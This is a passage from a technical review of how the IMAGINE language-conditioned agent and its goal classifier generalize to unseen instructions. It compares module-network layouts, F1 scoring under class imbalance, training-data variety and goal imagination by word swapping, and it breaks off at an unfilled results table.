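The reward model has a module for each of the 12 words in the instruction language. The modules share an image filter, but each has its own multipliers and offsets for the filter's output. This technique, called FiLM, resembles IMAGINE's gate, although the gate can only shrink a feature and FiLM can also amplify, reverse or shift it. The instruction's grammar determines how the modules connect. In the example above, the image passes through "circle" and then "red", and separately through "square" and then "blue". Both results enter the "north of" module. The network then takes the maximum of each feature over the whole grid, so a match in any cell can count, much as a match in any object satisfies IMAGINE's OR.

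IMAGINE's engineers separate the objects and their properties, leaving the network to learn how words combine, whereas AGILE's network learns to find the objects and its engineers specify how words combine.

Trained on all 990 instructions, the reward model agreed with the true reward in up to 99.5% of cases. To test transfer, Bahdanau and colleagues withheld 10% of the instructions and found that performance on them was the same as on the others. They give no separate figure, and the result is for the trained agent, not the reward model alone. The test is also easier than IMAGINE's plant goals. With 90% of the instructions still in training, most words probably still appear in many combinations, and some instructions mean the same as others. For instance, moving the agent east of a square is the same as having the square west of the agent.

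A version of AGILE that reads the instruction with an LSTM, as IMAGINE does, succeeded 97.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for the version with word modules. But the LSTM version trained on all the instructions, and there is no result for it on withheld ones. The AGILE results therefore don't show that transfer requires connecting modules according to the grammar.

Another AGILE experiment supports the idea that recognizing a goal transfers more easily than achieving it. After training, the experimenters made all red squares immovable. The agent's success on instructions involving red squares fell from 98% to 52%, although nearly all of these instructions could still be carried out. They then froze the reward model and trained the agent further using the model's outputs as reward, which raised success to 69.3%. This resembles IMAGINE's agent learning to water plants, except that the instructions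 were familiar and only the physics had changed, so the reward model did not have to judge an undescribed goal.

AGILE also learned instructions that can't be judged one object at a time, such as arranging four blocks in a line or a circle. By human judgement, the agent succeeded in 92% of episodes with four blocks on the grid and 24% with eight. The rate was lower with eight mostly because the other blocks got in the agent's way.

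### How the layout of modules affects transfer

A network's modules can be badly connected. Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Systematic Generalization* with SQOOP, a dataset of images that each contain five letters or digits. The network answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether an A is left of a B. The 36 characters and four relations give 5,040 questions.

In the hardest version, training includes only one partner for each left-hand character. If A is paired with B, training covers questions about A and B in all four relations, but none about A and C. The network trains on 144 questions and has to answer the other 4,896. Every version has a million training examples, so the harder ones have fewer questions but the same amount of data. Both characters appear in every image, so finding them is not enough to answer the question. When the answer is "no", the image also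 contains distractors that make similar questions true.

The experimenters built networks from three identical modules, one for each word of the question, and varied only how the modules were connected. They also tested FiLM and MAC, two general-purpose networks without the question's structure built in.

| Network | How it processes the question | Result on unseen pairs, hardest version |
|---|---|---|
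| Tree | Two modules each examine the image for one character, and a third relates their outputs | Almost no errors |
| Chain | The modules work in sequence, and only the first receives the image | Little better than chance |
| Chain with shortcuts | As in the chain, but every module also receives the image | Similar to the general-purpose networks |
| MAC | Repeated steps that attend to parts of the question and image | 13.7% errors |
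| FiLM | An encoding of the whole question scales and shifts image features | 34.7% errors |

The chain performed well when training covered all the questions, so it could represent the task, but it did not generalize. The tree and the chain use the same modules and neither has a language encoder, so the layout must explain the difference in their results. There is no similarly controlled comparison for IMAGINE's shared network, gate and OR.

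The right layout was also hard to learn. Bahdanau and colleagues trained a network to learn whether to use a tree or a chain. When it started with a 10% probability of using the tree, its error rate in the hardest version was 32% with one type of module and 48% with another. When the starting probability was 90%, both error rates were below 0.5%. In another experiment, they fixed the layout as a tree but let the network learn which words each module should respond to, and its error rate averaged 27%.

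IMAGINE's experimenters chose its layout themselves, and it matches Playground's grammar, in which every goal concerns either the hand or a single object. The SQOOP results suggest that this match may matter as much as the use of modules, and that a network might not find such a layout on its own. The comparison is limited because SQOOP's modules correspond to words, while IMAGINE's copies of one network correspond to objects. IMAGINE also still mixes all the words of a sentence in its LSTM, which the tree layout in the SQOOP experiments avoids.

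More varied training reduced the need for a built-in structure. With two partners per character instead of one, the network that learned its own word assignments was almost perfect in nine of ten runs. MAC's error rate fell from 13.7% to 9.2% with two partners and to 0.5% with 18. Even in the hardest version, three of MAC's 15 runs had error rates of about 0.5%, and in those runs a separate part of the network focused on each of the two characters.

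*How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) later looked at how many separate modules a network needs. On SQOOP with five characters per image, sharing one module across all sub-tasks and using a different module for each both worked almost perfectly. With only two characters per image, which gives the network less variety to learn from, separate modules generalized significantly better. IMAGINE's scoring network is at the shared end of this range because it uses the same weights for every predicate, colour and object word.

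In Playground, the partner's sentences give the classifier far more varied examples of colours than of "grow". If the results on SQOOP carry over, IMAGINE's classifier should find new pairings of colour and object much easier to judge than goals about growing plants.

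## Training on descriptions and measuring transfer

The agent gives a positive label to the goals that the partner has just described and a negative label to the other goals it knows. If the partner left out a true sentence, the agent would record a false negative.

Negative examples accumulate much faster than positive ones. When a green lion grows, the agent gains five positive examples about growing and perhaps a few about where the hand is or what it holds. If the agent already knows all 191 described goals, it also gains about 180 negative examples. A narrow goal such as "grow blue parrot" may go hundreds of episodes without a positive example.

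### The training schedule

Colas and colleagues correct the imbalance when they assemble batches, the groups of examples that the network processes before each adjustment of its weights. The procedure repeats throughout the agent's training:

1. The agent plays 1,200 episodes and stores the labelled final states.
2. It sets aside a random 20% of these episodes (240) for validation, which means that it uses them only to decide when to stop training.
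3. It draws batches of 512 examples from the rest of its memory. Each batch contains every known goal at least once, and 20% of the examples for each goal are positive.
4. It trains for up to 100 epochs, each consisting of one batch. It stops sooner if the F1 score on the validation episodes has not improved for ten epochs in a row.

With 191 known goals, a batch can fit fewer than three examples of each, so the 20% figure can be true only as an average over many batches.

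The fixed share trains the classifier on rare goals as much as on common ones, but it also makes "reached" more common in training than in the states the agent visits. Suppose a goal is true in 1% of those states and the classifier's outputs are accurate probabilities for its training batches. An output of 0.5 then corresponds to a real probability of only about 4%. This hardly matters for a familiar goal, because the state's features determine the output. For a held-out goal with uncertain outputs, it could produce many false "reached" outputs.

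### Stopping on described goals

The validation episodes have labels only for described goals, so the stopping rule can't select for transfer. If two versions of the classifier both score 0.98 on described goals, the rule ranks them equally, even if one scores 0.8 on held-out goals and the other 0.4.

Relying on ordinary validation data has also hurt generalization in other work. *The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) studied networks that translate English sentences into logical formulas, using COGS, a dataset whose test sentences combine familiar words in new ways. The original baseline, whose training was stopped early based on ordinary validation data, reached 35% accuracy on the new combinations. Training without early stopping raised this to 65%, and further changes to the network raised it to 81%. Three variants all had 100% validation accuracy, but their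 accuracy on new combinations ranged from 62% to 80%.

*Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) reports a related problem in language-model agents doing household tasks in a text-based world. Validation loss, a measure of prediction error, reached its minimum within the first few epochs, but the agents' success on unseen tasks could keep improving long after that. Success on familiar tasks also kept improving, so part of the problem was using loss as the measure. IMAGINE's rule avoids that part by using F1.

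There is also evidence that ordinary validation can be good enough for selecting models. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, trained more than 5,000 image-recognition models and tested them on new combinations of attributes such as shape and colour. Selection measures designed for such combinations did no better than ordinary validation data.

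The stopping rule probably does limited damage in IMAGINE, because each stop ends only one update and training resumes 1,200 episodes later. Colas and colleagues describe 48,000 episodes as halfway through a run, which implies about 80 updates in a full run. The rule also can't explain the classifier's F1 of 0.64 on held-out goals, because that score comes from a separate experiment in which the network trained for 300 epochs and had levelled off after about 150.

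One remedy is to validate on new combinations as well. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) considers adding some examples from the test distribution to the validation set, although Keysers and colleagues warn that this leaks information about the test. Csordás and colleagues reply that developers need a way to measure progress, and suggest making the test harder than the validation set. IMAGINE's agent could validate on new combinations without the experimenters' help. It could leave a few described goals, such as "grasp any pig", out of its training batches and use the partner's descriptions of them to check for transfer, though this would leave fewer training examples.

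### Collecting the states

In the supervised study, which trained the classifier separately from the policy, recordings of a randomly acting agent contained too few successes for some goals. Such an agent grows a lion, for example, only if it happens to grasp food or water and carry it to the lion before the episode ends. Keeping the share of positive examples in each batch fixed doesn't solve this, because it repeats the same few successes without adding new positions, shades or surrounding objects.

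The experimenters used trajectories from an agent that had already trained alongside its own classifier. This makes training the classifier in advance circular, because a good classifier needs data from a competent agent, and the agent needs a classifier to become competent. Colas and colleagues see this as a reason to train the two together. As the policy improves, the agent reaches more goals and gives the classifier more varied positive examples.

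They also checked whether learning both at once holds the policy back. One group of agents learned with a classifier that was itself still learning, while another used the finished classifier from the supervised study from the start. The two groups performed about equally well. (The experimenters used the finished classifier as a substitute for the true rewards, which would have made training about 18 times slower.)

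The classifier is trained on final states but tested on states from any point in an episode, which matches how the agent uses it. This also changes how often the goals are true. For example, "grow any lion" is false for most of an episode, even a successful one, because the lion doesn't grow until food or water reaches it.

### What an F1 score measures

Accuracy is a poor measure when a goal is rarely achieved. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the standard example. If 1% of cases are positive, a classifier that labels every case negative is 99% accurate but finds no positive cases.

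The F1 score ignores correct rejections. Precision is the share of "reached" outputs that are right, recall is the share of reached cases that the classifier finds, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose that "grasp any fly" is true in 100 of 10,000 test states. A classifier correctly labels 80 of these as "reached" and wrongly labels 198 of the other 9,900 as "reached". Its accuracy is 97.8%, but only 80 of its 278 "reached" outputs are right, so its precision is 0.29. Its recall is 0.80 and its F1 is 0.42. If a policy trained on these outputs, 71% of its rewards would be false.

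The score also depends on how common the goal is in the test set. Let r be the recall, f the share of unreached states that the classifier wrongly accepts, and p the share of states in which the goal is true. Rearranging a formula from *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) gives

F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f(1 − p)/p)

The table applies this to three invented classifiers. The eager one is the classifier from the example above.

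| Classifier | Recall | Wrongly accepted | Accuracy, goal true in 1% of states | F1, goal true in 1% | F1, goal true in 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0% | 0% | 99.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Eager | 80% | 2% | 97.8% | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| Cautious | 50% | 0.1% | 99.4% | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The eager classifier's F1 doubles when the goal becomes more common, even though the classifier hasn't changed. The cautious classifier does better than the eager one when the goal is rare, but worse when it is common. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) shows that such reversals can occur with real classifiers, and warns that researchers could exploit them by choosing a favourable test set.

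*Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on language models that grade other models' answers, recommends averaging recall with the share of negatives correctly rejected. This average doesn't depend on how common the goal is. It is 0.89 for the eager classifier and 0.75 for the cautious one. But the frequency of the goal matters for an agent that learns from the classifier's outputs, because it determines how many of the rewards are false. It seems better to keep F1, measure it on the kind of states the agent will visit, and report precision and recall with it.

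A classifier can also get a middling F1 while making a simple mistake. For example, it might ignore the word "red" in "grasp red tree" and accept any held tree. If a third of the held trees are red, its recall is 1, its precision is 1/3 and its F1 is 0.5. A score of 0.64 is therefore not far above what a classifier could get on this goal without combining the colour and the object.

### Comparing 0.64 with 0.94

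Karch and colleagues tested the classifier on eleven "grasp" goals from the colour, "animal" and "fly" categories, where it averaged 0.94. IMAGINE's classifier averaged 0.64 over all 64 held-out goals. The different mix of goals could account for the whole gap. If IMAGINE's classifier also averaged 0.94 on those eleven goals, an average of only 0.58 on the other 53 would bring its overall average to 0.64.

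But the comparison can't establish that the mix is the cause, because the classifiers also differ. The one that scored 0.94 takes objects in pairs so that it can also judge goals such as grasping something to the right of a dog. Karch and colleagues trained it on the same trajectories with new labels for one-object and two-object "grasp" goals. These labels may have made the eleven test goals easier. In IMAGINE, the partner uses "animal" only after "grow", but the grammar for the pair experiment also allows sentences such as "grasp any right_of animal thing", from which the pair classifier could learn what an animal is. A fair comparison would train both classifiers on the same sentences and test them on the same eleven goals.

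The score of 0.64 also varies more between training runs than the score of 0.94, with a standard deviation of 0.22 compared with 0.04, so some runs probably scored near 0.4 and others above 0.8. An agent practises its imagined goals with only one classifier, so the average of 0.64 is a poor predictor of how well a particular agent will do.

### Measuring transfer during joint training

When the classifier and the policy learn together, Colas and colleagues track the classifier's F1 on held-out goals using the trajectories from the supervised study. Every run uses the same test set, so scores can be compared between runs and over time. But a different policy collected those trajectories, and both papers caution that the scores may not reflect the classifier's true transfer during joint training.

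A fixed test set could make the classifier look better than it is. Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts "grow red tree" whenever the hand brings food to a red tree. An agent that practises only described goals has little reason to do this, so a test set built from its trajectories would contain few such states, and the error would barely lower the score. An agent that practises growing red trees brings them food about half the time at first. It would trigger the error often, and the false rewards would encourage it to keep bringing food.

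The set could also make the classifier look worse by including situations that the current agent never encounters. A goal may be much more or less common in the recorded trajectories than in the agent's own experience, which changes F1 even if the classifier's error rates stay the same.

Karch and colleagues found that the classifier seemed to transfer less well than the policy, especially on the colour and "fly" goals. This doesn't mean that the policy generalizes better than the classifier, because the two are measured differently. The policy's success rate is measured in scenes arranged so that the goal is possible, while the classifier's F1 is measured on another agent's trajectories and drops whenever the classifier wrongly marks a goal as reached.

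The choice of scenes can also make a test too easy. With only three objects, a scene often contains just one red object or one tree, so an agent could succeed at "grasp red tree" by understanding only "red" or only "tree". Colas and colleagues checked for this by adding distractors such as a red cat and a green tree, and the policy's success rate hardly changed (98.1% with distractors, 97.5% without). They tested the policy on described goals, but the same distractors would be at least as useful for testing the classifier on held-out goals.

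The experimenters could keep the fixed test set for comparisons and add new states from the current agent at regular intervals. They already have the rules for labelling these states correctly, and the labels would not affect training as long as the agent never received them.

A report on a classifier's transfer should then include:

- **Scores by category:** precision and recall as well as F1, and a statement of whether any overall average gives equal weight to goals or to categories.
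- **Spread over seeds:** the standard deviation for each category, and the scores of the individual runs if they vary widely. An average of 0.64 could mean that every run was mediocre or that some succeeded and others failed.
- **Source of the states:** which policy collected them, whether it had practised the held-out goals, whether they come from the end of an episode or from any point in it, and how often each goal is true in them.

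## Which kinds of goal transferred and which did not

The classifier learned to judge held-out goals in every category except "flower". Colas and colleagues tracked its F1 score in each category while it trained alongside the policy, and it transferred well in the other four after about 25,000 episodes, roughly a quarter of a full run. They also measured how often the policy achieved held-out goals before it had practised any of them. The table describes their results in words, as they do, because they plot the category scores as curves without printing the values.

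| Category | Example | Classifier | Policy before practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour with object | "grasp red tree" | Good | Excellent |
| Unknown object word | "grasp any flower" | Failed | Failed |
| Predicate with category | "grasp any animal" | Good | Excellent |
| Predicate with object | "grasp any fly" | Good | Excellent |
| Predicate with other dynamics | "grow any plant" | Good | Average |

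If every goal counts equally in the classifier's reported average F1 of 0.64, the 44 plant goals must have averaged at least about 0.48, because perfect scores on the other 20 would contribute only 0.31 to that average. If the classifier scored 0 on the "flower" goals, the minimum for plants rises to about 0.66. So the classifier applied "grow" to plants to a considerable extent, perhaps with help from descriptions such as "grow any red thing".

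The modular policy achieved about half of the held-out goals without practice, while a flat policy achieved less than 20%. The verbal grades are consistent with the modular policy's rate. A policy would average 52% if it succeeded on 95% of attempts at the colour, "animal" and "fly" goals, half of those at the plant goals and none of those at the "flower" goals. The overall rate therefore mostly reflects the plant goals, even though the policy almost always succeeded in three other categories.

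Colas and colleagues argue that the policy can't exceed 50% on plant goals before practice, because it brings food as often as water. This limit applies if both supplies are in the scene, as an earlier version of the paper states. But in the published description, the partner adds only water for plant goals, and one other object is chosen at random. Food would then appear in about one scene in 32, and a policy that carried over whatever supply it found would nearly always succeed. Either the test scenes contained both supplies more often than the published description implies, or the policy had some other difficulty with plants.

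### Why "flower" failed

When the experimenters test "grasp red flower", the word that the partner never says affects each stage of the network:

1. The code for each word selects that word's own weights in the LSTM. An LSTM with a memory of 100 numbers has 400 of these weights per word.
2. Training changes a word's weights only when the word occurs in a sentence. The weights for "flower" therefore keep their random starting values, between −0.1 and 0.1.
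3. After reading "grasp red", the LSTM updates its memory using these random values. The resulting encoding doesn't match that of any sentence in training.
4. For a correct verdict, the gate computed from this encoding has to suppress the type entry for flowers and pass the other 31.

The descriptions train the network to suppress the flower entry along with the entries for the nine other plant types for "grasp any plant", and to pass it for "grasp any rose", so that a held flower doesn't count as a rose. But no described sentence requires a gate that suppresses the flower entry alone.

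A classifier that used "grasp" and "red" but not the noun would still score poorly, because it would accept any held red object. If the hand held all 32 types equally often, only one acceptance in 32 would be correct, for an F1 of 0.06. Even a classifier that accepted only red plants would score 0.18.

The scene for "grasp red flower" contains a red flower and two random objects, each of which is red about a third of the time. A policy that ignored the noun and picked at random among the red objects would therefore succeed in 70% of attempts. The trained policy nevertheless failed on the "flower" goals, which supports Colas and colleagues' view that the new word also interferes with the familiar words around it. However, this is only indirect evidence about "grasp red flower", because they grade all eight "flower" goals together and four of those involve growing.

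The classifier would have to do three things to judge "grasp any flower" by elimination: detect that "flower" is new, identify which object types already have names, and match the word to the remaining type. But the network has no input that distinguishes untrained weights from trained ones. Training could encourage elimination by repeatedly introducing new words and checking the classifier's predictions before the partner explained each word. An encoder pretrained on ordinary text would avoid the problem because it would already encode some of the word's meaning.

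To test whether the missing word is the whole problem, the partner could say "grasp any flower" but still withhold the versions with colours. "Grasp red flower" would then be a new pairing of a known colour and a known object. The original experiment did not test such a pairing with this goal, so the failure is weak evidence about systematic generalization.

### Does the classifier transfer better than the policy?

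A NeurIPS reviewer of Colas and colleagues' paper thought that practice helps because classifiers generalize more easily than policies, but offered no measurement. Karch and colleagues' results suggest the opposite for colour and "fly" goals. However, this comparison uses two different kinds of score, one of them measured on another agent's trajectories.

The difference in scoring could produce the gap by itself. Suppose the policy picks up the fly in 95% of attempts, and the classifier recognizes 95% of held flies but wrongly accepts 1% of other states. If the hand holds a fly in 1% of the test states, the classifier labels about 99% of the states correctly, but its F1 is only 0.65, so the policy looks far better.

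The policy's success on "fly" goals helps locate the source of any real errors by the classifier. The policy and the classifier receive the sentence through the same encoder, so if the policy reliably picks up a fly when asked, the encoding of "grasp any fly" must contain the necessary information. The classifier's errors would then have to come from its gate or its scoring network, which the policy doesn't share.

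The plant goals best support the reviewer's explanation, since the classifier did well on them and the policy was only average. Practice can also help most on these goals. On the colour, "animal" and "fly" goals, the policy already succeeded without practice, so the classifier could do little to improve it.

A fairer comparison would give both networks the same choice. The experimenters could place a fly, a cat and a lamp in a scene and count how often the policy picks up the fly when instructed to. They could also give the classifier three final states, each with a different object in the hand, and count how often it gives the highest score to the state with the fly. Guessing would succeed a third of the time in both tests.

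The closest existing comparison comes from Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*. They trained two versions of one network, a classifier and an agent, on instructions such as "find a red ball" and withheld some pairs of colour and shape. The classifier received a still image of two objects and answered "left" or "right". The agent moved through the scene and had to bump into the correct object. The classifier's accuracy fell from 95% on the training instructions to 80% on the withheld pairs, while the agent's was 100% on both.

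Hill and colleagues attribute the difference to the many views of each object that the agent receives as it moves. IMAGINE has a similar imbalance, because its classifier learns from one state per episode while its policy learns from every step. But Hill and colleagues' classifier identifies a target before anything has happened, rather than judging whether a goal has been reached. Extra views would also help less in Playground, because its features are clean. The experiment shows that a policy can transfer better than a classifier trained on the same instructions, but not that this happened in IMAGINE.

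### Interpreting the map of sentence encodings

Colas and colleagues' map groups the sentences by predicate and colour but hardly by object type. The policy's excellent results on "fly" goals are one reason to doubt that this means the encoder represents colours better than objects, and so that colours should transfer better.

The grammar could also affect which groups appear on the map. Colas and colleagues made the map with t-SNE, a method designed to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours. They used a perplexity of 20, which means that t-SNE considers roughly 20 neighbours for each sentence. The grammar has 38 "grasp" sentences for each colour but only four for each object type. Sentences about one colour can therefore fill a whole neighbourhood on the map, while those about one object type are too few to do so, even if the encoder represents both equally well.

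The map also leaves open whether "red" has the same effect in a new sentence as in familiar ones. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, use a more informative measure for image-recognition networks. They call a representation linearly factored if the vector for a combination is the sum of separate vectors for its parts. For IMAGINE's encoder, written here as E, this would mean that

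E("grasp red tree") ≈ E("grasp red cat") + E("grasp green tree") − E("grasp green cat")

If this held exactly, the held-out sentence would also get a suitable gate. Before the sigmoid, each gate entry is a weighted sum of the encoding's entries, so "red" and "tree" would each add the same amount to it as they do in the training descriptions. Experimenters could check the equation for any trained encoder without running the agent.

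Uselis and colleagues found that a network can misclassify new combinations of properties even when its features contain the right information. When their networks had trained on 25% to 75% of the possible combinations, a simple classifier fitted to examples of all combinations could read each property from the features with 100% accuracy, but the networks' own accuracy on unseen combinations was only 60% to 80%. When training covered more than 75%, the features became close to linearly factored and accuracy on unseen combinations exceeded 90% on most datasets. So a new combination could still produce the wrong gate in IMAGINE, even though its encodings contain the object type.

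### Which training conditions produce transfer

Hill and colleagues tested how an agent's experience affects its ability to follow new instructions. The agent received images and had no built-in way to separate them into objects. In one experiment, it learned to find every object in a simulated 3D room and to lift some of them. It then lifted the remaining objects with near-perfect accuracy. This transfer is much like that from "grow any fly" to "grasp any fly".

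Negation was harder. The agent learned instructions such as "find a box" for every object, but negated ones such as "find a not box" for only some. Each scene contained two objects, so guessing would be right half the time. In another experiment, the agent learned to lift ten objects and to put three of them on a bed, and was then tested on putting the other seven there.

| Task | Training condition | Accuracy on trained instructions | Accuracy on new instructions |
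|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 6 negated words | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Negation | 40 negated words | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Negation | 100 negated words | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Putting on a bed | 2D grid, fixed view of the whole scene | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Putting on a bed | 2D grid, view centred on the agent | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Putting on a bed | 3D room | 0.99 | 0.63 |

With six words, the agent did worse than guessing because it tended to go to the object it was supposed to avoid. More words made the training instructions harder to learn but improved transfer. The number of objects may also matter for putting, since the agent exceeded 90% in an earlier version of the task in the same room, before Hill and colleagues reduced the number of objects to ten.

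Centring the view on the agent accounted for most of the difference between the grid and the 3D room. Hill and colleagues think this helps because the agent always appears at the same place in its input. Playground provides a fixed view of the whole scene, as in the weakest condition, but it always lists the hand's coordinates in the same entries, so it may not share that condition's disadvantage. Language was probably not the main cause of transfer. In a separate task, an agent without instructions also generalized to new pairs of colour and shape, and its initial disadvantage almost disappeared with further training.

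The negation experiment doesn't separate the variety of the training data from its amount. Uselis and colleagues separate them by controlling how many values each property can take and how many combinations of each value occur in training. With three values per property and one combination for each, they increased the number of images fourfold, but accuracy still fell by 60% to 80% on unseen combinations. Adding more values or combinations did help. They used the test set to select each network's best version, so networks chosen without it would probably transfer less well.

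Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, also kept the number of training images constant. Their networks answered questions about scenes with several objects, and the test scenes used only combinations of properties, such as shape, size and material, that were withheld from training. The table compares accuracy on one of the three datasets for image features that divide the scene into objects and features that don't.

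| Variety of objects in training | Undivided features, small network | Divided features, small network | Undivided features, larger network | Divided features, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 69.5% | 76.5% | 85.4% | 82.5% |
| About half | 58.8% | 71.1% | 70.3% | 73.3% |
| About a quarter | 50.0% | 55.6% | 55.4% | 55.5% |

Dividing the scene into objects helped the small network at every level of variety, but it did not make up for a lack of variety. Kapl and colleagues also trained a network on the true properties of every object, which is close to what IMAGINE's classifier receives. It answered almost perfectly on familiar combinations, but its accuracy on new ones fell notably as the variety of training objects decreased, so clean features alone do not guarantee transfer. Accuracy on familiar combinations rose as variety fell, so a validation set made only of described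 goals could make a classifier look better when it transfers worse.

Image generation shows the same pattern. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports that covering more combinations with the same number of training images improved accuracy on withheld combinations, while adding more images of each combination did not. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) makes a similar case for language and cites a study in which a wider range of colours helped image models recognize new combinations of properties. But it notes that, for some phrases, very similar constructions in the training data seem to matter more than overall variety.

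Playground covers some kinds of combination much better than others. The partner names 90 of the 96 pairs of colour and object type (94%), but uses "grow" with only ten of the 20 animal and plant names. If Uselis and colleagues' thresholds applied here, colour goals should transfer reliably and plant goals only partly. The policy's results fit this prediction, although the difference may also arise because plants grow differently from animals. The classifier's results fit it less well, since Karch and colleagues found apparent weaknesses on colour goals. The thresholds come from networks that recognize single objects in images, so they are at most a rough guide.

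These studies still suggest how to choose descriptions when a partner can give only a limited number. Once the classifier judges "grow any lion" reliably, a description of a growing cactus will probably help more than another description of a growing lion. An experimenter could test this in Playground by fixing the number of labelled examples, having the partner describe growth for one, three or six types of plant, and holding out the rest.

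### Finding the cause of a failure

Similar scores can have different causes, so it helps to look at what the classifier accepts and rejects before changing its architecture or collecting more data.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Every goal containing a particular word fails, including simple ones | The partner has rarely or never used the word | Replace it with an invented word. If the verdicts stay the same, the classifier has learned nothing about the original. |
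| The classifier accepts a held red cat for "grasp red tree" | The encoding loses the noun in this combination | Compare the type entries in its gate with those for "grasp green tree". |
| "Grow any plant" gets a positive verdict only when an animal has grown too | The classifier has tied "grow" to animals | Use scenes in which only a plant grows. |
| The policy succeeds, but the classifier's F1 is low | The goal is rare in the test states, or the classifier accepts too much | Report precision and recall, and give both networks the same choice between objects. |
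| The classifier is accurate, but the policy fails | The new goal needs a different action | Record which objects the policy uses, then let it practise with the classifier's reward. |
| Scores on described goals are high, and more episodes don't improve held-out scores | The descriptions cover too few combinations | Add new combinations while keeping the number of examples fixed. |
| Held-out scores vary widely between runs | Several solutions fit the described goals equally well | Check whether the encodings in the better runs are closer to linearly factored. |

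## Training the agent on goals it imagines

A classifier that can recognize a grown plant helps the agent only once the agent tries to grow one. The agent needs a sentence such as "grow any plant" to set that goal, but its partner never says one. IMAGINE composes such sentences from the partner's other sentences.

### Composing goals by swapping words

If two known goals differ by a single word, the agent treats the two differing words as interchangeable. Colas and colleagues illustrate the method with three known goals:

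1. "Grasp red lion" and "grow red lion" differ only in their first word, so "grasp" and "grow" become interchangeable.
2. The agent also knows "grasp green tree", and replaces "grasp" with "grow".
3. The result, "grow green tree", is not a known goal, so the agent adds it to its list of imagined goals.

The idea comes from construction grammar, a theory of language in which children learn sentence patterns and fill the slots with words they have heard in similar positions. The method ignores meaning, so some of the sentences it produces make no sense. Because "grasp red lion" and "grasp red lamp" differ only in their last word, the method treats "lion" and "lamp" as interchangeable and turns "grow red lion" into the impossible "grow red lamp". It treats "any" and "blue" as interchangeable in the same way, and turns "grasp any red thing" into "grasp blue red thing".

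Once the agent knows all the described goals, the method yields 136 new sentences. Of these, 56 are held-out goals, 56 are instructions to grow furniture or supplies, and the other 24 jumble directions or colours. The method misses only the eight held-out goals that contain "flower", a word the agent never hears and so can't swap in. The agent therefore imagines 56 of the 64 held-out goals, a coverage of 87.5%.

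Precision, the share of imagined goals that are achievable, is less clear. The published paper gives 45%, but 56 of 136 imagined goals is 41.2%, as the April 2020 version reports. The difference may partly depend on what counts as achievable. The printed list classes "go left top" as unachievable, although a person would take it to mean the same corner as "go top left". Counting the four sentences of this kind as achievable would raise precision to 44%.

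The agent draws half of its goals from the imagined list. If it chooses evenly within each list, it attempts a given imagined goal once in 272 episodes and a given described goal once in 382, so it practises "grow red tree" more often than "grow red lion". It also spends about 29% of its episodes on goals it cannot achieve.

### Labelling past experience

Hindsight replay can also attach imagined goals to stored steps, so the agent can get most of its practice on these goals without choosing them at the start of an episode.

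Half of the time, the agent picks the substitute goal from whichever of the 40 candidates the classifier accepts, if any. Suppose the agent was trying to grow a lion and spilled its water on a red tree, which grew. The result satisfies six imagined goals: "grow", then "red" or "any", then "tree", "plant" or "living_thing". If the agent draws its 40 candidates uniformly at random from all 327 known and imagined goals, they will include at least one of the six about 54% of the time. The agent can then use the spill as practice for a goal it may not have imagined at the time.

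The agent relies on the classifier far more often than on the partner. Colas and colleagues run six copies of the agent in parallel, and after every two episodes, each copy trains on 50 batches of 256 steps. The classifier checks 40 candidate goals per step, so this training requires about half a million classifications, while the partner describes only two final states.

The agent also recomputes rewards with the current classifier whenever it replays a step, rather than storing them, so an improvement in the classifier corrects the labels of old experience as well as new.

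### How the agent learns to water plants

The plant goals are the clearest case in which the policy learns something new from the classifier. In one experiment, agents trained for 48,000 episodes before Colas and colleagues let them imagine goals. The agents brought plants food and water equally often until they began imagining goals, then gradually shifted to bringing more water.

The table shows what the classifier has to recognize in each case.

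| Action | Effect | Correct verdict | Does the partner name the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring food to a lion | The lion grows | "Grow any lion" reached | Yes |
| Bring water to a lion | The lion grows | "Grow any lion" reached | Yes |
| Bring food to a tree | No change | "Grow any tree" not reached | No |
| Bring water to a tree | The tree grows | "Grow any tree" reached | No |

For every "grow" goal, the classifier can check whether the right kind of object has increased in size, so what it learned from lions still applies to trees. In Colas and colleagues' plots, the policy's gate for "grow" goals passes the object's position as well as its change in size. The policy needs the position because it has to bring a supply to the object. It also has to choose the right supply, and it can't learn from lions which one makes trees grow.

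At the start of practice, neither network contains the information that trees need water. The agent discovers this by bringing a supply to a tree, which either grows or doesn't. The classifier only has to detect whether the tree grew, and its output becomes the reward. Another network, the critic, learns to predict how much reward each action will lead to, and training shifts the policy towards actions that the critic rates highly.

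The ability to judge an outcome can therefore transfer to new cases even when the method of reaching it doesn't, provided that success looks the same in both old and new cases. If plants in Playground responded to water by changing colour and the partner called this "growing" too, the classifier would have no basis for recognizing the colour change as growth. Practice would then fail even if the policy happened to bring water every time.

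The way the partner arranges scenes makes it somewhat unclear what taught the agents to prefer water. Colas and colleagues attribute the change to the classifier's rewards. But if the practice scenes followed the published description, only about one in 32 would contain food. The agents may have learned to bring water because it was nearly always the only supply available and bringing it earned a reward. This explanation requires only that the classifier accept plants that have grown, not that it reject plants that have received food and stayed the same size. Practice scenes that always contained both supplies would distinguish the two explanations.

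### Success with and without imagination

Colas and colleagues measured success on all 64 held-out goals, with 30 attempts at each and ten training runs per condition.

| Policy | Success without imagination | Success with imagination | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
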